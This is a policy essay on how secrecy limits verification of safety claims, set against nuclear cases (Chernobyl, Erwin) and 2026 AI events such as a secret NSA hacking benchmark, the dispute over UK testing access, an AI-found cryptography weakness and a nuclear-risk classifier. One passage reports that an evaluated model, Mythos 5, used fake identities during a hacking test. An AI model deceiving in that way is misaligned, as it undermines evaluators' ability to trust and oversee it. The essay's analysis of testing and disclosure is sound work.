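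The Leningrad station belonged to the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons. The energy ministry was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl, but the weapons ministry didn't let energy ministry representatives join the accident investigation or read its papers. The day after the accident, a trainee from Chernobyl went to the Leningrad control room but couldn't look at the shift log, because the station's director had forbidden staff to share such information with energy ministry employees. The official explanation was a factory defect in the burst channel. Yusov and colleagues say that nobody has yet published the investigators' findings.

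*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an official inquiry by safety experts who advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, supports the main point. It found that the Chernobyl staff did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. The experts blamed a lack of communication between the operating organisations and did not single out secrecy. Yusov and colleagues give plausible reasons for that lack of communication, but these depend on people's recollections.

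Part of the lesson reached Chernobyl as a rule that, after 1975, required operators to shut down an RBMK if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the reactor. A Chernobyl operator said in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that staff there and at other plants thought the limit was for spreading power evenly through the reactor. They didn't know that going below it also strengthened the steam feedback. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA translated, noted that the operating procedures did not treat the limit as a safety limit.

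The operators broke the rule during a test on the night of 26 April 1986. They probably didn't know how far below 15 rods they had gone, because the computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. According to the Soviet commission, the designers understood the danger of having too few rods in the reactor but did not explain it to the operators, who might have acted differently if they had known.

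The operators needed very little of the evidence from Leningrad. They only had to know that the limit kept the reactor from running out of control, and telling them so would have revealed nothing about a bomb. Similarly, the assessor of the soufflé model might require its distributors to block photographs, because novices get most of their help by sending pictures of egg whites. A distributor who thinks the block is meant to save computing costs might remove it for paying customers. The assessor can avoid this by labelling the block a safety condition, even if it keeps the reason secret.

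Better communication might not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. In 1983, engineers at Ignalina, another RBMK station, discovered that reinserting fully withdrawn control rods could briefly speed up the reaction instead of slowing it, because of how the rods were built. The chief designer told the other stations and promised to correct the problem, but made no changes. A 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl had also exposed weaknesses in the design, and little changed after that either. The IAEA's experts blamed a poor attitude to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, but still considered some of the operators' actions very badly judged.

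### An incomplete account of Chernobyl

The Soviet government also gave foreign experts an incomplete account of the disaster. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, its scientists blamed an unlikely series of violations by the operators. They did not mention that the control rods could speed up the reaction. The IAEA's advisory group, which had no evidence about whether the operating rules were sound, found the explanation plausible and repeated much of it in its first report.

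The Soviet scientists had supplied data on the positions of the control rods and the reactor's power just before the accident. When analysts elsewhere used these data in their own calculations, some soon found it hard to reproduce the power surge that the Soviet scientists had described. They looked for another possible cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. In 1992 the advisory group shifted much of the emphasis from the operators to the design and cleared the operators of some of the violations.

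Without those figures, the analysts would have been much less likely to find the mistake. Someone who receives an AI safety conclusion could likewise catch some errors with only part of the evidence, if that part includes enough figures to check against each other. But the analysts also had independent knowledge of reactor physics, whereas a recipient can't calculate from first principles how well a model should do on a hacking test.

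### The spill at Erwin

On 6 March 2006, a solution of highly enriched uranium spilled at a factory in Erwin, Tennessee, where Nuclear Fuel Services made fuel for the US Navy's reactors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* puts the amount at nine gallons and notes that the spill could have started a nuclear chain reaction. No workers were hurt, but the plant closed for seven months.

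The public heard nothing about it for more than a year. In 2004 the office in charge of naval reactors had found what it considered protected information about the company's navy work on the website of the NRC, which regulates such plants. CBS News reported that the NRC responded by sealing every document about the company and about the only other firm licensed to handle highly enriched uranium. The NRC removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and also sealed the papers explaining the policy.

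The NRC investigated the spill and changed the company's licence. The public had 20 days to request a hearing on the changes, but the notice of this right was marked "official use only", according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007). Nobody requested a hearing. World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* reports that the spill became public through the NRC's annual report to Congress.

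In June 2007 the commissioners told their staff to reconsider what the agency withheld about the two companies. In July NRC (2007) announced that it had released the order changing the licence, a redacted transcript of a closed meeting with the company, and a review of the company's performance. People affected by the order got a new 20-day period to request a hearing. The order mainly set out how the company would improve its approach to safety and described no current security issues, so there had been little reason to keep it secret.

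There is no sign that secrecy made the factory more dangerous, because the regulator knew about the spill and acted, but local people lost the chance to question whether the regulator had done enough. The NRC mistakenly withheld documents based on which company they concerned instead of what they contained. An AI institute could easily make the same mistake by classifying everything about a model because a defence agency uses it.

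### Does the comparison hold for AI?

A power station and a warhead are separate objects, and the data that show the station is safe differ greatly from the data needed to build the warhead. The AI model that a government wants to allow as a product can also be the weapon it fears, in which case the assessor has no separate civil model to describe.

Even so, findings about a single model vary in what they give away, and most have a fairly close nuclear counterpart.

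| AI finding | Nuclear counterpart | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| How long a filter holds off people trying to evade it | How fast a reactor's containment leaks | It measures the protection, not what an attacker could build |
| How a developer reports and handles incidents | A port's emergency plan | Outsiders can read it without learning the design |
| A score on a hacking test | The power of a plutonium reactor | One number bears on both safety and military value |
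| Methods for drawing out a model's best performance | Calculations of how a warhead explodes | Work done for safety can also make the weapon better |
| The steps at which a model helps someone make a weapon | A warhead's design | It is close to a set of instructions |
| The general idea of a safeguard | The idea of a coded lock | A rival can copy it without detailed help |
| Exactly how a safeguard works | The construction of a coded lock | It can show someone how to get around the protection |

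A safeguards claim can rely mostly on findings that resemble reactor data, while an inability claim depends more on findings that resemble warhead data.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the best case that safety can still be separated from capability. It argues that safety research and performance research are separate streams, so countries can cooperate on security while limiting what they share about improving performance. It notes that commercial developers are often willing to publish their work on evaluation and on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. For example, a developer can describe a model's refusal to give bomb instructions, which is a safety measure, without teaching anyone detailed nuclear physics, which is a capability.

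Nuclear history gives this reply some support. The US government took about ten years to separate civil reactor data from weapons data, and AI institutes have been trying to sort their findings for only a few years.

But AI safety research and capabilities research often overlap. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better at refusing harmful requests, but also at following instructions in general. RAND is concerned about this overlap. Two countries could also agree on how to test models' hacking skills but refuse to share their best models' results.

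Nuclear weapons also differ from some AI risks in the materials they require. Somebody who learned how a warhead works would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to get. Similarly, a criminal who obtained a leaked finding about AI and biological weapons would still need a laboratory and practical skill, so the nuclear comparison holds fairly well there. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a criminal who already has access to a model and learns how to make it break into hospital computers may need nothing else.

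Ding's explanation suggests that rivals could first cooperate on AI by sharing incident reports and broad safety procedures, which one country can explain to another in a speech, like the idea of a lock. A "permissive action link for AI", which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions as a proposal, would be harder to share because engineers would have to show each other how their systems work. Checking another country's claim that its AI lacks a dangerous capability would require the same sort of contact, so the governments with the most reason to want that evidence are often the least likely to get it.

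Smaller countries could have trouble too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that if a club of technologically advanced states governs AI, it could deepen the division between members and other countries, as critics have said of nuclear agreements. Members might see one another's evidence and expect everyone else to accept their conclusions. After 1958, Britain belonged to a very small club of this kind while France was left out, and within about 12 years the United States was looking for ways around its own rules.

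## What governments and AI developers disclose and withhold in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told US agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking skills. The order makes no provision for sharing the results with other governments. Over the next six months, Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to at least one new American model. Britain's cyber agency then learned through classified channels that American AI companies had made a discovery, which neither government would describe in public.

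### A secret test with a secret threshold

The White House gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting several other officials. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

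Developers don't have to take part, but one that does can ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order's 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues proposed as a minimum for outside evaluators.

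The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Details withheld from the public could therefore still leak.

### What the label tells a foreign government

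The label "covered frontier model" describes a model's capability, not its safety. A foreign government told that a model is covered knows that the NSA considers it good at hacking, but not whether the developer's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it. The label also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, so a model without it could still be dangerous.

A missing label is harder to interpret, because the model may be below the threshold or may not have been tested. Suppose that the United States published every label, that its test was always accurate, and that 30 of 100 models were above the threshold. If the developers of 10 of those 30 stayed out of the scheme, 80 models would have no label, and 10 of those 80 (12.5%) would be above the threshold. A foreign government could conclude that a particular unlabeled model was below the threshold only if it knew that the NSA had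 tested it. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the labels or a list of the models tested.

The label is more useful to a rival because, like a failed test for dangerous capabilities, it suggests which model to steal. Keeping the threshold secret helps less once models are on the market, because a rival could run its own hacking test on them and compare the strongest unlabeled model with the weakest labeled one. If the first solved 60% of the tasks and the second 65%, the rival could roughly estimate the skill level that worries the NSA.

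The way a developer releases a model may also reveal that the model is classed as covered. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anyone who had read the executive order might suspect that the NSA had classed Mythos 5.1 as covered, though a developer could have other reasons for a limited release.

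### Arguments about the secret benchmark

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) opposes the scheme but gives the main argument for keeping the benchmark secret, that adversaries who saw it could work out which attacks the US government can and can't detect. A secret benchmark also stays out of training data.

Both arguments justify hiding a test's questions, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the number of questions, how long each model gets to answer, or how often the test misses a dangerous model.

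Hickok objects that too few people can check the NSA's work. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. Outside researchers won't know the threshold or how consistently the NSA applies it, and a developer's own staff may not learn their model's result if they lack a security clearance. Hickok adds that, days after the order, news outlets reported that the administration had asked CAISI, the civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

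Hickok also expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. They have reason to doubt it, because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job and might prefer other countries to use a model whose weaknesses it knows.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision about each model, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as third-party assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu also wants NIST, the US standards agency, to publish the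 criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order gives none.

This would probably make the test more accurate without exposing its contents. It would do less to persuade a foreign government, because the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. Foreign hosts of American warships had the same problem with safety reviewers who worked for the US government. An assessor from an allied country would be more convincing, but the United States would have to let foreigners see the benchmark.

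### Britain loses early access

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of such testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In July the institute had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a hacking test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) says Anthropic didn't explain the exclusion or link it to that finding.

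Another explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

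The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American systems, and it makes sense to fix the worst ones before more people use it. But the institute is a close ally's testing body, and its work before release helps find dangers while the developer can still correct them. The official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. If so, either the institute's earlier tests followed an American review or the government applied the policy inconsistently.

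On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again share models with Britain before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which carried Reuters' account of that report, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

### A model is worth more than a verdict

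The dispute concerned access to the models rather than to US conclusions about them. With a model, the institute can run its own tests, read the transcripts and reach its own conclusion. It also learns how capable the model is and may find uplift pathways. It would learn only the result if the United States shared its conclusion instead of the model. No press account of the dispute reports that the United States offered Britain its conclusions while Britain waited for the models, and the account of the reversal doesn't mention sharing conclusions either.

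The United States could have shared its conclusion with little risk to security. Saying that it had tested the model and considered it safe to release with specified safeguards wouldn't have helped anyone find a flaw in an American computer. Saying that it needed another month to fix the flaws the model had found would have revealed more, but Britain could have guessed that from the delay.

Britain would still have had good reason to prefer testing the model itself, because a second test can catch what the first one missed. The careful assessor described earlier passes 10% of dangerous models, and a model it passes has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. If two such assessors made independent mistakes, both would pass only 1% of dangerous models, and a model that passed both tests would have about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The benefit would be smaller if both governments used similar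 questions and missed the same things.

Recognition would save time but remove this second check. A country that can't test models itself would lose nothing, but a government with a well-funded testing institute, such as Britain's, may not want to give up the check. Britain is therefore a poor guide to how most countries would respond to an offer of bare verdicts.

### A discovery that nobody would describe

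In December the United States shared a warning with Britain. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Most encryption on the internet depends on elliptic curves or on RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Governments are replacing both with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers.

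Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They consulted the government about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Rivals could have used the dates to infer how quickly the models were improving.

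On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that he wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

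Martin doesn't report whether the NCSC checked the mathematics or only accepted the American account. The NCSC's confirmation would be strong evidence if British mathematicians had repeated the attack, but it would add little to the NSA's claim if they had only read a summary. The NCSC could have explained how it checked the discovery without naming an algorithm.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that the company, which handles a large share of web traffic, had also received a briefing. Some independent experts knew the details too but, as Soghoian understands it, had sworn to keep them secret. Those who broke their promise risked losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers.

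| Who | What they had seen | How urgent they called it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings | Not an immediate threat to the public, but both will switch their own systems by mid-2027 |
| NSA, advising operators of classified and military networks | What the companies reported | "Immediately accelerate" the switch |
| NSA and two other US agencies, in a statement for everyone | What the companies reported | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
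| NCSC | A classified account from the United States | No immediate threat, and no change to its 2030 deadline for the most important systems |
| NIST | Unclear | "Aggressively accelerate" the switch, with a faster timetable to follow |
| Cloudflare | A briefing | Serious |

NIST's position on the secret discovery is unclear. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but, as Soghoian points out, it didn't seem to address that discovery. Its statement seems to concern a theoretical attack, published by Anthropic on 30 November, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. Readers could easily mistake the statement for reassurance about the secret discovery.

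### One discovery, several levels of alarm

The NSA signed both American statements, and both can be true. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, however, took them to mean that the government saw no immediate threat but the NSA disagreed.

A threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few people. Cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggested that the attack might already work but be too expensive for all but a few organisations. Whitehouse went further than the American assurance, saying there was no immediate threat. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

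The audiences also need to protect their secrets for different lengths of time. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a better attack arrives. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people would mind if somebody read their Amazon purchases in 75 years. An attack that becomes practical in 2035 is therefore a serious problem for a spy agency in 2026, but not for most shoppers.

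The agencies could have prevented much of the confusion by stating whom the threat affected and over what period. The scope of a safety case includes this information. A verdict that an AI model is "safe to release" needs it too, since a model could be safe for the public to use and still help a well-funded state break into a ministry.

### The advice gives away the target

On the day of the announcement, Valsorda guessed what the secret was, concluding that somebody had probably broken or greatly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda based this guess on published NSA guidance that told operators to look for and replace several kinds of encryption, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The list therefore covered P-256, a smaller curve in wide use, and it also included a signature method that uses another curve of about the same size. RSA was not on the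 list, and the NSA accepted a large version of it as a temporary measure.

The guidance didn't mention a breakthrough in building quantum computers either. A quantum attack would not be a significant threat without one, so Valsorda inferred that the new attack runs on ordinary computers.

A good objection to this reading is that the NSA might simply have been repeating an existing rule. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, none of the listed methods is approved for US national security systems. The NSA also doesn't say in the guidance that anybody has broken them. But Valsorda noticed that the agency now allowed a combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because it was the quickest to install. This change is better evidence of a new problem than the list alone.

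Soon afterwards, according to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had said P-256 was broken, with the warning that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people. By 5 December, the rumours had become specific enough that Cook (2026) considered, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. The NSA had not confirmed Valsorda's reading.

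If Valsorda is right, the guidance also reveals roughly how powerful the attack is. The best publicly known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve, far beyond any computer, and 2¹⁹² on a 384-bit curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the new method halved both exponents. The smaller curve would then take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich government could manage, and the larger one 2⁹⁶, about four billion times as many. By accepting the larger curve, the NSA implied that the attack can't yet break it. A rival could infer that the attack is strong enough to break the smaller curve but not the larger one.

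Bellovin similarly thought the treatment of RSA suggested that AI had made no progress on factoring. By giving defenders useful advice, the US government had also told everyone else where to look.

An AI institute would face the same problem if it warned hospitals about a model. Advice to update all software would reveal little but be hard to act on quickly. Advice to replace a particular brand of patient database would be much more useful, but it would also show criminals which product the model can break into. Organisations could act on the cryptography warning without knowing which old method was weak, because the new standards can replace both elliptic curves and RSA. Warnings about AI models will often lack such a general remedy.

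### How people reacted

In *Prince* (2026), a report on the Cloudflare chief executive's response, Constantin wrote that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low. Bitcoin depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so the fall was plausibly a response to the guidance. Prince advised engineers to assume the problem also affected RSA. According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), Prince first told people "do not ignore this", then backed away from that statement and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack found those guidelines unclear and recommended other people's interpretations of them.

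Other experts asked for calm. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly. Such evidence would have been hard to find while anyone who had it was keeping it secret.

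Soghoian feared that organisations would panic and replace their encryption too fast, at great expense, and disable important systems in the process. Soghoian also raised the possibility that the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years and exploited them. There is no public evidence that it did, but a spy agency that asks for trust without showing its reasons will attract this suspicion. Soghoian observed that the NSA was nevertheless the most useful source of technical information that week.

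The British prime minister's office publicly agreed with the NSA's assessment that the risk might be serious but was neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). This is the closest any government came in 2026 to publicly recognising another's secret finding about AI. However, Britain had a classified briefing and a long intelligence partnership with the United States. It also had little to lose by believing the warning, since it already wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption. A country that wrongly accepted a passing safety result would take a much greater risk.

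The companies' names did not stay secret for long. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified them on Thursday, the day after the announcement, and that they confirmed it on Saturday. From then on, potential thieves knew which companies had models capable of such discoveries. The method may not stay secret for long either, because the two companies found the weaknesses separately and both acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs".

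### Could they have proved it?

Google kept its quantum circuit secret but published a cryptographic proof about it, while Anthropic and OpenAI published nothing similar. If Anthropic and OpenAI can fully break an elliptic curve, they could prove it with a simple test. A sceptic would create a private key, publish only the matching public key, and ask the companies to work out the private one. A correct answer would show that the attack works without revealing how.

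Such a demonstration would have drawbacks. It would reveal which curve is vulnerable and cause more alarm than a cautious statement. It might also be impossible if the attack needs too much computation to run or only weakens the curve.

The companies could prove that they have an attack by using it, but this wouldn't prove their reassuring claims that nobody else can afford one and that the post-quantum standards are safe. Similarly, one successful break-in shows that an AI model can hack a particular system, but no single failed attempt shows that it can't. A government that wants others to believe that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to share more about how thoroughly it tested for that capability.

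### A nuclear test whose results the developer doesn't see

Anthropic has also accepted conclusions without seeing all the evidence. To test its models for nuclear risks, it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a safety report from May 2025, the NNSA runs its own classified tests of the models and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

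The law on nuclear secrets makes it hard for the National Nuclear Security Administration to give developers graded transcripts of its tests. To judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct, the tester has to know the correct answer, which is usually Restricted Data. A developer could learn from the grades which of the model's claims about bombs were true.

The NNSA did find a way to share useful information with Anthropic, which in August 2025 described a filter the two had developed together. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In early tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless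 ones.

People can follow the list without knowing all the physics behind it, as with the control rod rule at Chernobyl. But Anthropic has to trust that the NNSA chose the right signs, and the public has to trust both. The 95% figure from artificial conversations also may not hold for a skilled physicist who deliberately avoids the usual vocabulary.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised another doubt in Wired in October 2025. If the model's training data never included sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any doesn't show that the NNSA's questions were thorough. An outsider can't settle this without knowing what was in the training data and what the NNSA asked. A foreign government would get less information than Anthropic, so it would be even less able to judge.

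### Outsiders who read the redacted passages

A developer can let a trusted outsider read the passages it removes from a public report, as Anthropic did with METR for its report on Claude Opus 4.6. With ordinary redaction, readers have to guess what was removed, but METR commented publicly on these passages, so readers could at least tell that they didn't contain the main argument.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, says that in some circumstances outside experts will review the company's risk reports with few or no redactions and comment on them publicly. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, so readers would want to know how it chose them and whether it could stop them from publishing criticism.

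Governments could copy the method by letting an allied expert with a security clearance read the evidence behind a classified verdict. The expert would then publish one paragraph stating whether the evidence supports the verdict and whether the secret parts change the conclusion. The NCSC did something similar in December, although it commented only on whether the discovery was real. A rival state would probably not accept the ally's word, and the government that issued the verdict would probably not let the rival's expert see the evidence.

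### Three sets of rules on redaction

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish reports on new models. The largest must also publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each removal in the public version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

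New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers make similar redactions to their published safety plans but gave state officials more access. The attorney general and the homeland security division could request a plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

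The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on private disclosure. Developers who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models. The public may get only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. These summaries can omit anything that would undermine the developers' safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

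Suppose the developer of the soufflé model finds that photographs of egg whites are the uplift pathway. Under California's law, the developer could omit the finding from its public report and say that it had removed a result to protect public safety. No state official would automatically receive the omitted text. Under the EU code, the AI Office would be told about the photographs, while the public might see only a general statement that the developer had found and blocked one source of risk.

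California's rule is better for a foreign government that has to rely on public documents, because it at least reveals that something is missing and roughly why. But the explanation can itself be a clue, especially if a developer redacts part of its section on hacking and cites national security. The law therefore lets the developer say less when an explanation would cause the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent.

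The EU's rule is better for a regulator deciding whether to admit a model, but it lets developers redact the AI Office's copy where national security laws that apply to them require it. An American company would still have to report its own hacking tests, because Executive Order 14409 makes the government's benchmark secret but not those tests. But if the NSA told the company that its model was a "covered frontier model" and classified that fact, the company could lawfully leave the designation out, and the AI Office might not know to ask about it.
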